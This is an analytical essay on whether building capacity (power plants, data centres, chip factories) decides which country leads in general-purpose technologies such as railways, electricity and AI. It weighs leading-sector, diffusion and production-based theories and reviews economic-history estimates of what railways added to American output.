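# Does the capacity to build physical infrastructure decide who leads in general-purpose technologies?

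## What the question asks and how its terms are defined

Governments, companies and scholars disagree about what puts a country ahead in artificial intelligence (AI). China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to Yew and Wen's *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026), while the United States leads in frontier models (the most capable ones) and in the advanced chips that run them. Some analysts expect the country that can build power plants, data centres and chip factories fastest to lead. Others think the deciding factor is invention, or the spread of the technology through ordinary firms.

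Railways, electricity and semiconductors provoked similar arguments, and their outcomes are now known. That history is useful because many of the current claims about AI come from interested parties. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warns that the United States cannot keep its advantage while an "electron gap" with China persists, and blames regulation for slow construction. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds supercomputers that use a lot of electricity, calls electricity the key constraint on AI growth. Both want more power for their own machines, though they may still be right.

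### What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors using it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in a paper circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates their three criteria as pervasiveness, improvement and "innovation spawning". Most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge, so the label describes those at the high end of a scale.

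Electricity qualifies most clearly by its spread. In 1894 it supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry. By about 1929 adoption had levelled off, and industries had adopted it more or less together. Computing spread more slowly and less evenly. By 1975 a few sectors already held more than five per cent of their capital in computers and software, while some others adopted little before 1985. Computing qualifies mainly by the other two criteria. Its price fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. Patents and trademarks also surged far more during computing's rise than during electricity's, although patents are a rough proxy for invention.

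AI is a candidate general-purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were still buying their first bulbs. They regard the effect of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) on innovation itself as a crucial open question.

Some definitions also require economic effects. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) includes higher productivity throughout the economy, and Jovanovic and Rousseau elsewhere require a "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, object that if the definition admits only technologies with large effects, researchers can no longer ask when general-purpose technologies have large effects. Their example is the laser, which is used in shops, hospitals and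 astronomy and made many new things possible, but fitted into the existing economy without upheaval. The economic historian Alexander Field, who is sceptical of the whole category, gives the cotton gin as the opposite case, since it did one job but arguably mattered a great deal.

The objection of Bekar and colleagues seems right, and it matters more than usual when the subject is national leadership. Whether a country gains from a general-purpose technology is part of the question, so the gain should not be guaranteed by definition.

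### Whether railways qualify

Railways are an obvious case for studying how much the capacity to build matters, because they earn nothing until somebody lays the track. In *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) include railways and electricity networks among the technologies that need large sunk investments before they yield any value. They observe that the spending on computers could come afterwards and gradually. AI grew out of computing, but its dependence on large data centres arguably makes it somewhat more like railways than earlier computing was.

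Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that the spread of technologies matters more than their invention for the rise of great powers, does not count railways as a general-purpose technology because they lack a variety of uses. A railway moves goods and people, whereas electricity lights rooms, drives motors, plates metal and runs computers. Bekar and colleagues agree that railways lack this variety but still count them. Their narrower definition requires that a technology "has many uses" across most of the economy, while their wider one requires only that it be "widely used" there. Railways, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship meet only the wider definition. Bekar and colleagues prefer it because they think economists learn more by studying all these technologies together.

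Cave and colleagues also include railways, but more for their economic effects, because they are interested in technologies that look narrow at first and end up transforming the whole economy. Their criteria still include a wide variety of uses, so they presumably count what people did with cheap transport rather than what a locomotive does. They disagree with Bekar and colleagues' claim that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, noting that gas competed hard with electricity for British households in the 1930s. Railways also had a rival in canals. The Bridgewater Canal had halved the price of coal in Manchester well before the first steam locomotives.

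Counting railways as a general-purpose technology adds one of the most construction-heavy cases to the record. It probably also makes the capacity to build look more decisive, because a merchant could send goods by rail without changing much about how he worked. Factory owners, by contrast, got the full benefit of electric power only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to follow the order of production. Railways are therefore a fair test of what construction can do for a country, but a poor guide to how much trouble firms will have in using something as many-sided as AI.

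### Building, owning, inventing and spreading

Building capacity is a country's ability to finance, permit, manufacture and complete large physical works quickly and cheaply. It differs from the stock of existing infrastructure, which earlier generations may have built. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* measures stock when it counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But China has added generating capacity much faster, with nearly 2,000 gigawatts since 2020 compared with roughly 200 in the United States, according to the analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Historical statistics such as miles of track or installed horsepower also usually record the stock, so they are easy to mistake for measures of building capacity.

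Innovation capacity is the ability to be first to produce new technologies and major improvements. Diffusion capacity is the ability to get a technology into productive use across many sectors and firms. Ding draws this contrast in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), using the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970 as his example. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it devoted a larger share of national product to research and development than any other country. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet in one comparison of several countries across nine areas of technology, it ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout the economy. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry used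 technology that was, on average, as good as that of the United States or Western Europe. By the 1970s, Soviet productivity growth had slowed.

Countries that score high on pioneering new methods usually also score high on using them, and Ding does not claim otherwise. The pioneer has a head start in using a method, and firms elsewhere often lack the tacit knowledge to copy it. Showing which of the two mattered therefore requires an exception, such as the Soviet case.

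Building capacity also overlaps with diffusion capacity, so the two need a dividing line. Running power lines to a district counts as building, and diffusion happens when the workshops there buy motors and learn to make money with them. A country can be much better at building than at diffusion. Ding treats China's high-speed railways as an exception to its generally slow uptake of industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software. Wang, writing two years later, credits China with better coordinated efforts than the United States to integrate AI throughout its economy, so even this classification of China is open to argument.

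### Three meanings of leadership

"Leading" in a technology can mean that a country is first at the frontier, holds the largest share of production, or gets the highest productivity from the technology across its whole economy.

Which country leads can depend on what "leads" means. In AI chips, the United States leads in frontier design and Taiwan leads in production. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips that supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, while a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Leading could also mean getting the most out of the chips in factories, hospitals and offices, which neither fact measures. The gap between advancing a technology and benefiting from it can also be wide across a whole economy. *Is China In A High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?* (Hammer and Yusuf, 2020) described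 a country whose scientific advances had yet to bring the productivity gains its government wanted.

Rival theories tend to define leadership differently, so two scholars could agree on every fact about electrification and still name different leaders. One older school judges leadership by a country's share of production in the leading sector, a new and fast-growing industry whose early profits supposedly lift the country that dominates it. Ding judges it by productivity across the economy.

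The choice also affects how surprising a claim about building would be. It is unsurprising that a country that builds the most chip factories will tend to make the most chips. It is a much bolder claim, and one that needs better evidence, that building also brings a country to the frontier or raises productivity in trades unrelated to construction.

### The physical chain behind AI

AI models depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run them. A company such as Nvidia designs specialised chips, a manufacturer such as TSMC fabricates them, and a data centre houses thousands of them and keeps them cool. Both the chips and the cooling need electricity. These inputs are complements: each is worth more when the others are plentiful, and the scarcest one limits output. Spare electricity, for example, does little for a country without chips.

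The binding constraint can differ by country. In the United States it is increasingly the grid. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build. In China it is chips. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run because it would have almost every advantage if it could get enough compute. He has changed his mind over the past year, partly because the gap in compute keeps widening.

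Governments have noticed that parts of the supply chain depend on few suppliers. Chip export controls are rules that restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Compute governance is the broader use of control over chips and data centres to monitor, limit or direct AI development. Open-weight models complicate both, because anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and run them. A country can obtain such a model without the compute to train it, but it still needs compute to use it widely.

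### What would show that building decides

If building capacity decides leadership, the historical record should show countries that build well taking the lead even in technologies they did not invent, and countries that invent but cannot build losing their lead. Either pattern alone is at most suggestive, since a builder may overtake an inventor because it has a bigger home market, and an inventor may fall behind because of a war.

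It can also be hard to identify the inventor. Bekar and colleagues describe electricity as an evolving body of knowledge to which the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line contributed, with no single critical invention. Field thinks the critical step was the steam turbine, which Bekar and colleagues place outside the technology of electricity. Anyone who claims that a country overtook the inventor of electric power by building infrastructure therefore needs to specify which invention they mean.

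The claim can also vary in strength. If building capacity is *necessary*, no country leads without it, and a single leader that builds badly would refute the claim. If it is *sufficient*, every country that has it leads, and one great builder that lags behind would be a counterexample. If it is merely *helpful*, it improves a country's chances or widens its lead, other things being equal. No single case can refute this last version, so testing it requires comparing places that are otherwise alike. Building capacity can also be necessary and still decide very little, because if every serious contender builds well enough, something else must explain which one leads.

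Trade makes it harder to judge whether a country must be able to build infrastructure in order to lead. The United States does not make enough of the transformers its power plants and grid need, as Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University told Yew and Wen, and it imports them from China among other places. Its chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories. A country that can buy what it cannot build may keep its lead for a long time, at least while others are willing to sell to it.

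Most of the standard economic measures speak to helpfulness:

- **Total factor productivity** growth is the part of output growth that added labour, capital and materials do not explain.
- **Social savings** are an estimate of what an economy would lose if it had to replace a technology with the next best alternative, such as railways with canals.
- **Market access** measures how many customers and suppliers a place can reach, giving less weight to those that cost more to reach.

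None of these is a measure of leadership. Railways could bring large social savings to two rival countries without changing their ranking.

Technological leadership can also lead to more building, because a rich country at the frontier can afford more of it. Construction therefore counts as a cause of a country's lead only if it came first, and even then something else may have produced both. Cave and colleagues studied five technologies and warn that the order of events does not establish causation and that a suitable baseline for measuring effects is often missing. They also found it hard to tell which factors were necessary, which were sufficient, and which could have substituted for one another. One country's history can therefore disprove a claim that building is necessary or sufficient, but a reasonable case that building decides who leads requires several histories, with different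 builders and different inventors.

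## What the rival theories predict

Scholars have three main explanations of how a country takes the technological lead. An older school of political scientists credits early innovation in a few new industries. Jeffrey Ding credits the slow spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. Dan Wang, and the management scholars Gary Pisano and Willy Shih before him, think a country stays inventive by making and building things. These explanations differ on when the gains from a technology arrive and which industries get them, so evidence from economic history could contradict any of them.

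### Early profits from leading sectors

Leading-sector theory is associated mainly with the political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, summarizes it as the view that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors" (quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation).

In the leading-sector account, a breakthrough creates a new industry, such as mechanised cotton spinning in eighteenth-century Britain. The country whose firms enter first faces little competition, so it earns monopoly profits while the industry grows quickly. Those profits pay for more innovation and eventually for political and military power. Rivals then learn to copy the technology, the profits shrink, and another country can take the lead with the next breakthrough. The gains should therefore come early and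 in one or two industries. The capacity to build infrastructure matters only if the leading sector needs a lot of construction, as railways and chip fabrication do.

A country that dominated the leading sectors of its time and still failed to overtake its rivals would be strong evidence against the theory. Ding thinks this happened to Germany, with its chemical industry before the First World War, and to Japan, with consumer electronics in the 1980s. He mentions both in an interview for *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast from the European think tank ECIPE.

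The theory would also be weakened if leading sectors were too small to lift a whole economy. British cotton production soared after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. But Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, writes that textiles contributed only a small part of the later growth in British productivity and income per head. A defender could answer that cotton also brought in foreign earnings and helped to pay for a navy, which productivity figures leave out. That defence works only if "leadership" means something other than having the largest share of the leading sector, because otherwise the theory is true by definition.

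### Late gains from diffusion

Ding first set out his alternative at length in his Oxford doctoral thesis (2021) and developed it in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that most of the gains from a general-purpose technology arise in the industries that use it, so no single industry can capture them. Each of those industries has to change how it works, which takes time.

Before factory owners gave each machine its own motor, many used electric motors to drive groups of machines through the old belts and shafts. Ding told ECIPE that the electric dynamo took about four decades to raise productivity across the American economy. Computers also took decades to affect the productivity statistics, although many people expected them to spread much faster because they needed little new infrastructure. This is hard to explain if slow construction is the main reason technologies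 spread slowly.

In Ding's view, technology diffuses faster in a country with many reasonably competent engineers. He calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure", which does not include physical infrastructure such as power lines. In his account, Britain pulled ahead in the Industrial Revolution less because of James Watt than because it had many ordinary mechanics who could install and adapt machinery. A government that believed in leading sectors would train the most brilliant scientists and try to stop their inventions from leaking abroad, whereas Ding would have it train a much wider group of people.

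His claim is narrower than the title of his book suggests. He tries to explain how technology made some great powers more productive than others, not everything about their rise. It would count against his theory if a country's productivity overtook that of rivals who were using the new technology more widely, if the gains came early and stayed in one or two industries, or if countries with many engineers adopted new technologies no faster than others.

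He has also made a forecast about AI, which he dates as a general-purpose technology from 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet showed how well deep learning worked. He does not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it first. A large jump before then would undermine his view of the time lag, but not necessarily his claim that diffusion decides who benefits.

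### Innovation from the factory floor

Supporters of the building thesis think production often comes before invention, though most people assume the reverse. In *Breakneck* (2025), Wang contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly society", which is good at blocking things. In *Empire of Engineers* (2025), an excerpt from the book, he notes that all nine members of China's top political body in 2002 had trained as engineers. Since 1980 China has built a highway network twice as long as America's and a high-speed rail network 20 times as extensive as Japan's.

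Those figures show that China can build. They don't yet show that building leads to innovation, for which Wang offers two mechanisms.

One way the capacity to build could lead to technological leadership is by making inputs cheap. Wang and Kroeber (2025), in *The Real China Model*, argue that China invested in "deep infrastructure", meaning transport, digital networks, the electricity grid and an experienced industrial workforce. Electricity now supplies nearly 30 per cent of the energy China uses, compared with 22 per cent in the United States, and they think its abundance made electric cars and high-speed trains easier to develop. They say officials expanded the grid to solve more immediate problems, such as power shortages in industrial zones. If so, the building came before the innovation, as the thesis requires.

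The other mechanism is process knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by making things. In an earlier essay, *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang compares it to cooking. Someone who has never cooked will probably not make a great dish, even with a well-equipped kitchen and a detailed recipe. Likewise, any company with enough money can buy the tools for making chips, but its staff also need to know how to store the wafers and how much current to use at each stage. Workers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Someone in Shenzhen might assemble iPhones one year and build drones or car batteries later.

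Wang and Kroeber's most vivid example is the electric car. Apple considered making one in 2014, when it was worth $600 billion, and gave up in 2024. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, worth $80 billion when it announced its plans in 2021, was selling cars within a few years, and in 2025 one of them set a record for electric vehicles at the Nürburgring track. Wang and Kroeber blame America's lack of manufacturing capacity and a suitable energy system. I am not fully convinced, because Tesla built an electric-car business in the United States, and Apple, which has its phones made in China, could have had its cars made there too.

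Pisano and Shih (2009) made a related argument about manufacturing in *Restoring American Competitiveness*. They use the term "industrial commons" for the research, engineering and manufacturing skills that many firms in an area draw on but none owns. When production moves abroad, process engineers lose daily contact with it and their expertise fades. Firms then struggle to research the next generation of manufacturing processes, and eventually they cannot develop new products that depend on those processes.

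Notebook computers followed this pattern. American firms began by outsourcing the assembly of circuit boards in the late 1980s. Their Asian contractors moved on to assembling whole computers, then to managing the supply chain, and then to design. By 2009 Asian firms designed nearly every American brand of notebook except Apple's. The damage can also spread from one industry to another. Battery development followed consumer electronics to Asia, so General Motors had to turn to South Korea for the Chevrolet Volt's battery.

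This is evidence about factories, and a country that is good at making phones may not be good at building power plants. Foreign customers also taught China a good deal. *Breakneck* credits Apple and Tesla with helping to develop China's engineering communities, according to the review *What makes a manufacturing superpower?*. Roads, ports and cheap power presumably helped, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the know-how.

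The building thesis would be wrong, at least as a general rule, if countries that stopped making a technology went on inventing it for decades. Chip design looks like such a case. In 2009 Pisano and Shih listed "fabless" chips, whose designers own no factories, among the products that the United States had already lost the ability to make. Yet Nvidia, which relies on TSMC's factories, now leads in AI chips. Pisano and Shih allowed for a few high-tech industries in which manufacturing matters little to new products, and chip design may be one of them. They could also say that losing the ability to invent takes longer than 17 years, but unless they say how long, no evidence could count against them.

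The Kindle e-reader is similarly ambiguous evidence. Shih told Harvard Magazine in *Q&A with Willy C. Shih* that its key technology came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but that nobody could make the device in the United States. He takes this as a warning, but it also shows that the loss of manufacturing capacity had not stopped Americans from inventing the technology.

Process knowledge is hard to measure, as Wang and Kroeber admit, and American Affairs observes that *Breakneck* relies more on narrative than on statistics. The book is therefore more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

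Wang also acknowledges that the debt behind China's railways and bridges drags down growth. Wang and Kroeber add that solar manufacturers compete so hard on price that they have little money left for research, and that China's leaders seem willing to accept slower growth in return for self-sufficiency and technological progress. Wang and Ding could therefore both be right about China, since it could have the largest share of production in many advanced industries and still have low productivity across its economy.

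### Why inventors and users both hold back

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology, also built a mathematical model that explains why such technologies tend to develop too slowly. The model helps show what infrastructure can and cannot do.

In the model, one industry supplies the core technology, such as chips, and many others use it. Call the quality of the core technology *z* and its price *w*. Each using industry *a* chooses how far to advance its own technology, *Tₐ*, so as to maximise

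πₐ(w, z, Tₐ) − Cₐ(Tₐ)

where πₐ is what the industry earns before paying for research and Cₐ is the cost of the research. The key assumption is that

∂²πₐ / ∂z ∂Tₐ > 0

A better core technology makes research by the industries that use it more valuable. Better electric motors, for example, made it more worthwhile to redesign factories. In turn, more advanced users buy more of the core technology, which gives its supplier more reason to improve it.

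Neither the supplier of the core technology nor the industries that use it receive the full benefit of their own research. If the supplier charges more than its production cost, it takes some of the gain from the users' innovations, so they innovate less. If it charges only that cost, it has nothing left to pay for its own research. When one user industry advances, it also enlarges the market for the core technology and encourages improvements that help all the others, but nobody pays it for doing so.

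Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that, under their assumptions, an ordinary market produces a worse core technology than would be best for society, less innovation by its users, and possibly fewer users. They call the result "too little, too late". The proof covers a single technology and the industries that use it, but does not include countries, so it does not predict which country will lead.

Infrastructure isn't a separate part of the model either, but it fits fairly naturally. A workshop far from a power line faces a very high price for electricity. Extending the line lowers *w*, which makes electricity worth using for more industries, and their demand encourages further improvements. Builders can also be important customers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that railways needed better steel for rails, and that the resulting improvements helped other industries. The American military, the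 Bell telephone system and IBM played a similar role in electronics.

But the technology's users still have to do their own work, which can take a long time. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models growth in two phases. In the first, productivity grows slowly or even falls while the economy accumulates the inputs that a new technology needs. In the second, there are enough of these inputs and growth accelerates. A country that builds quickly should get through the first phase sooner if power lines are among the missing inputs, but it will still have to wait for any missing engineers.

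### What building is worth when innovation is scarce

A small example shows how much depends on whether building can make up for a lack of innovation. The numbers are the author's illustration and do not describe any real country. Let *B* stand for building, *I* for innovation and *Y* for output, and give the two inputs equal weight:

Y = (½Bᵖ + ½Iᵖ)^(1/p)

The number *p* describes how easily one input can replace the other. Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Building then rises to 4.

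| How the inputs combine | *p* | Output if innovation stays at 1 | Output if innovation rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (the average) | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cobb-Douglas (the square root of B × I) | approaches 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Strict complements (the smaller input) | approaches −∞ | 1 | 2 |

If innovation stays at 1, quadrupling the amount of building raises output by 150 per cent when the two are perfect substitutes and has no effect when they are strict complements. In the harmonic case, output stays below 2 however much the country builds. So we can infer little about a country's prospects from how much it builds unless we also know what else it is short of.

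The example treats innovation and building symmetrically. A country with innovation at 4 and building at 1 would have the same output as one with innovation at 1 and building at 4, and would gain most from building more. The last column is closer to Wang's view, because he thinks building increases innovation. If it does, building more raises output even when the two are strict complements. He and the sceptics therefore disagree largely about whether building increases innovation, and by how much.

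### Ding's three cases and the role of machine tools

Ding tests his theory on Britain's rise during the First Industrial Revolution, America's overtaking of Britain during the Second, and Japan's unsuccessful challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. In each case he asks whether the gains came early or late, whether they were concentrated or widespread, and which institutions mattered. He also considers other explanations, such as foreign threats and differences between types of capitalism. The Japanese case is especially useful because leading-sector theory seems to predict that Japan would overtake the United States, and it never did. Because three cases are very few, he adds a statistical comparison of software-engineering education and computer use across a larger group of countries.

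The American case matters most for the question of building. Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but Ding finds that the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools throughout its industries. These tools cut and shape metal, and could do so accurately enough to make interchangeable parts. Broad engineering training helped them spread. Ding reports that the number of American engineering schools rose from 6 in 1862 to 126 in 1917.

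Electricity probably came too late to explain how the United States took the lead. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book in *Asia Policy*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) date the surge in American productivity to the late nineteenth century. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories at the turn of the century and over 80 per cent by 1930, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. If Ding is right, building electrical infrastructure did not put the United States ahead, though it may have extended its lead.

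The growth in engineering schools is weaker evidence than it appears. Growing industries need engineers, so some of the schools may have been a result of America's success. The country also had a wide market and rich natural resources, which the economist Brad DeLong, whom Wang quotes, mentions alongside its engineering skills. Railways helped to create that market, and interchangeable parts are most profitable for a firm that sells large numbers of the same product. Building infrastructure may therefore have played an important role even if the case for machine tools is right.

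Ding and Wang both think that ordinary engineers matter more than famous inventors. Ding emphasises schools and training, while Wang focuses on factory experience and fears that it will disappear when the factories do. Studying a country with many engineering graduates but few factories would help show which of them is right.

### Whether infrastructure can be left out

Ding assumes that basic infrastructure cannot explain differences among advanced nations, because they all have it. His British case gives this some support. Some historians argue that Britain industrialised first because it had cheap coal. Ding told ECIPE that the Netherlands also had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery began to spread, but made less use of the machinery than Britain did.

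The assumption is open to question. Ding studies great powers, and if they all had good infrastructure, his cases cannot show what happens when one power's infrastructure falls behind. Physical supply also matters in his account of Britain's rise. He told The Wire China that the key general-purpose technology was "the spread of access to cheap iron", and cheap iron requires mines, furnaces and transport.

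Advanced countries can also differ in how much infrastructure they have and what it costs to use. Comparing electricity per head is one way to check whether they differed in 1912. They clearly differ today, as China's much faster growth in generating capacity shows. Ding's assumption seems reasonable for office computers, which could plug into an existing grid, but it is much riskier for AI if the grid cannot supply the data centres.

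### Objections to the diffusion theory

The *Asia Policy* reviewers mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. Their objections are to what Ding proposes instead.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that Ding does not specify in advance which educational institutions work. He risks looking at a country where a technology spread widely and concluding that its institutions must have been good. Ding concedes that he gives no precise recipe. He says the institutions have ranged from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but they have always served to broaden and standardise engineering knowledge. This only partly answers the objection, because testing the theory would require measuring engineering skills before a technology spreads and then checking whether they predict where it spreads.

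Drezner raises a similar problem about the technologies. If nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy, the theory is not much use for looking ahead. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify them earlier, for example by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", because it says little about who wins and loses from diffusion or why a government would make investments that take decades to pay off. Ding agrees that this needs more work. He suggests that the benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many groups, whereas support for a leading sector benefits a smaller, more concentrated group. He is less sympathetic about the practical difficulties for politicians, and says his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers.

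David Kang doubts that Japan is a fair test, because its population was so much smaller than America's that it was never likely to have the larger economy, however well it used computers. China, with four times America's population, would need only a quarter of America's output per head to match its total output. Ding replies that he is interested in productivity as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan's output per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent, while China's total output is now only about 65 per cent. Ding's reply is a good one if leadership means productivity, but Kang's objection still has force if it means having the largest economy.

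Wei and Solingen also think that Ding focuses too much on what happens inside each country. A country may depend on foreign suppliers or technical standards, and its rivals may be able to cut it off. They also wonder whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If AI can do engineering and research, a shortage of human engineers may matter less than it did in Ding's historical cases, and a shortage of chips or electricity may matter more.

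## Estimates of what railways and electricity added to national output

It is hard to measure how much railways or electricity added to a country's output, because economic historians have to estimate what the country would have produced without them. Their estimates for American railways in 1890 range from about 3 per cent of national output to about 27 per cent, mainly because they make different assumptions about how the rest of the economy worked.

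### Fogel's America without railways

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without its railways. Farmers and merchants would have used wagons, rivers and canals instead, perhaps including some new canals that he thought feasible. The basic formula for the social saving is

social saving = (P_other − P_rail) × Q

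where P_rail is the price of moving a ton one mile by rail, P_other is the price by the next best means, and Q is the number of ton-miles that the railways carried.

Fogel estimated that without railways the country would have lost only 2.7 per cent of its annual output, or about ten days' production, according to *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024). Much of this loss was the value of land that he assumed farmers would abandon.

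He also had reason to think that such a figure overstates the loss. The formula assumes that people would still ship everything they used to send by rail, however expensive the wagon. In practice they would give up the least valuable shipments and lose less. Social savings therefore looked like an upper bound on the loss, and it was lower than anyone who thought that railways had made the American economy would have expected.

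Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, borrowed Fogel's title but used a different method. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, by rail, water or wagon, and used these costs to work out each county's market access:

MA_o = Σ_d (τ_od)^(−θ) × L_d

Here L_d is the population of each other county *d*, τ_od is the cost of trading with it, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as costs rise. A new railway line in Ohio can therefore improve market access in Iowa. In figures that Hornbeck and Rotemberg later used, moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon. Since water was cheaper than rail, railways were valuable because they went to places that boats could not reach.

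Between 1870 and 1890, if a county's market access grew by 1 per cent more than another's, the value of its farmland rose by about 1.1 per cent more. From this Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64 per cent. More canals would have made up 13 per cent of the loss, and better country roads 20 per cent.

The 64 per cent loss is far larger than Fogel's 2.7 per cent because it measures the fall in the value of farmland, which reflects many years of future income, and farmland was only one part of the economy. The published version of the paper puts the annual loss at 3.2 per cent of output, close to Fogel's estimate despite a quite different method. Both methods assumed that the rest of the economy was already using labour, materials and capital efficiently.

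### What changes if factories were too small

Hornbeck and Rotemberg drop that assumption. Suppose a shoemaker could spend another $100 on leather and wages and make shoes worth $120, but no bank will lend him the money. If a railway brings him more customers and he expands anyway, the economy gains $20 for every extra $100 he spends. Neither the saving on freight nor the price of land will necessarily include that $20.

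They digitised census figures on manufacturing by county and industry for 1860, 1870 and 1880 to find out how common such cases were. Their main sample has 1,802 counties. On average, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. They should have spent the whole dollar if there were constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and no market distortions. The 20-cent gap suggests that manufacturers were using too few inputs, perhaps because they charged high mark-ups or could not borrow.

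For each input, the gap between what a little more of it would produce and what it would cost is

gap = α − s

where α is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 per cent more of the input, and s is spending on that input as a share of revenue. The census did not record α, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer it from each industry's national pattern of costs.

They then find that a county whose market access grew by one standard deviation more between 1860 and 1880 (24 per cent more) had about 20 per cent more "productivity", by which they mean revenue minus the cost of inputs. Revenue rose by 19 per cent, and spending on labour and materials rose by almost as much. Manufacturers were not getting noticeably more out of each worker or ton of iron. The number of establishments rose, while their average size hardly changed. The gaps did not shrink. Railways made inefficient counties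 bigger, and because manufacturing had been too small to begin with, this expansion alone raised productivity by their measure.

A comparison of counties cannot give a national total, because one county may have grown by drawing workers from another. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore build a model of trade among all the counties and remove the railways from it. The result depends heavily on what happens to the population:

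| American population in 1890 without railways | Loss of national productivity | Fall in workers' real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 33% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 27% | None, by assumption |

The 5.5 per cent excludes the extra cost of transport, so they add Fogel's 2.7 per cent, which brings the total to 8.2 per cent, about three times his estimate.

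The 27 per cent loss measures how much smaller the economy would have been, not how much poorer its people, because it comes from assuming that people would have left the United States, or never come, until those who remained were as well off as before. In the version with the smallest national loss, workers lose a third of their real wages.

I doubt that two-thirds of the population would have been missing. Removing the foreign-born population of 1890 and the white American-born children of immigrants cuts the total by only a third, and the loss is then 14 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between the extremes.

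### Why the upper bound fails

Fogel thought that the more people adjusted their shipping in response to losing the railways, the smaller the loss would be, because they would avoid the most wasteful shipments. But when firms are too small, this response makes the loss larger, because forgoing a shipment may also mean forgoing the production of goods, such as shoes, that were worth more than they cost to make.

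Multiplying three figures from the version with the falling population gives most of the 27 per cent loss. The average gap across inputs adds up to 0.132, the average county's inputs fall by 1.11 log points (about two-thirds), and the counties' combined revenue is 1.6 times national output because they sell materials to one another. The product is 0.234 log points, or a loss of about 21 per cent. The rest arises because production also moves away from the counties with the largest gaps.

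If the gaps were zero, this whole loss would disappear and only the older estimates would remain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find a fall in land values worth 3.5 per cent of output a year, close to the 3.2 per cent in the earlier market-access study. Their estimates are therefore higher than Fogel's because of the gaps, and differ so much from each other because of the population.

Neither assumption is safe. They had no detailed data on spending outside manufacturing, so they assumed that a county's farms were as far from efficient as its factories. If only manufacturing had gaps, the estimated loss falls from 27 to 16.5 per cent. They give a 99 per cent confidence interval of 24.7 to 26.9 per cent for the larger figure, but it covers only chance variation in the measured gaps, so it greatly understates the real uncertainty.

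The same caution applies to their most quotable result, that the money invested in railways earned society 48 per cent a year. They add $285 million in private returns, $414 million from higher land values and $3.2 billion from higher productivity, then divide the total by the railways' cost of $8.1 billion. The $3.2 billion is the 27 per cent loss expressed in dollars. If that loss were 5.5 per cent instead, and the gain in land values stayed the same, the return would be roughly 17 per cent.

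Railway owners captured only 7 per cent of the total gain by the original estimate, and about a fifth by the smaller one. Most of the gain went to other people in both cases, so a country that leaves railways entirely to private investors may build too few.

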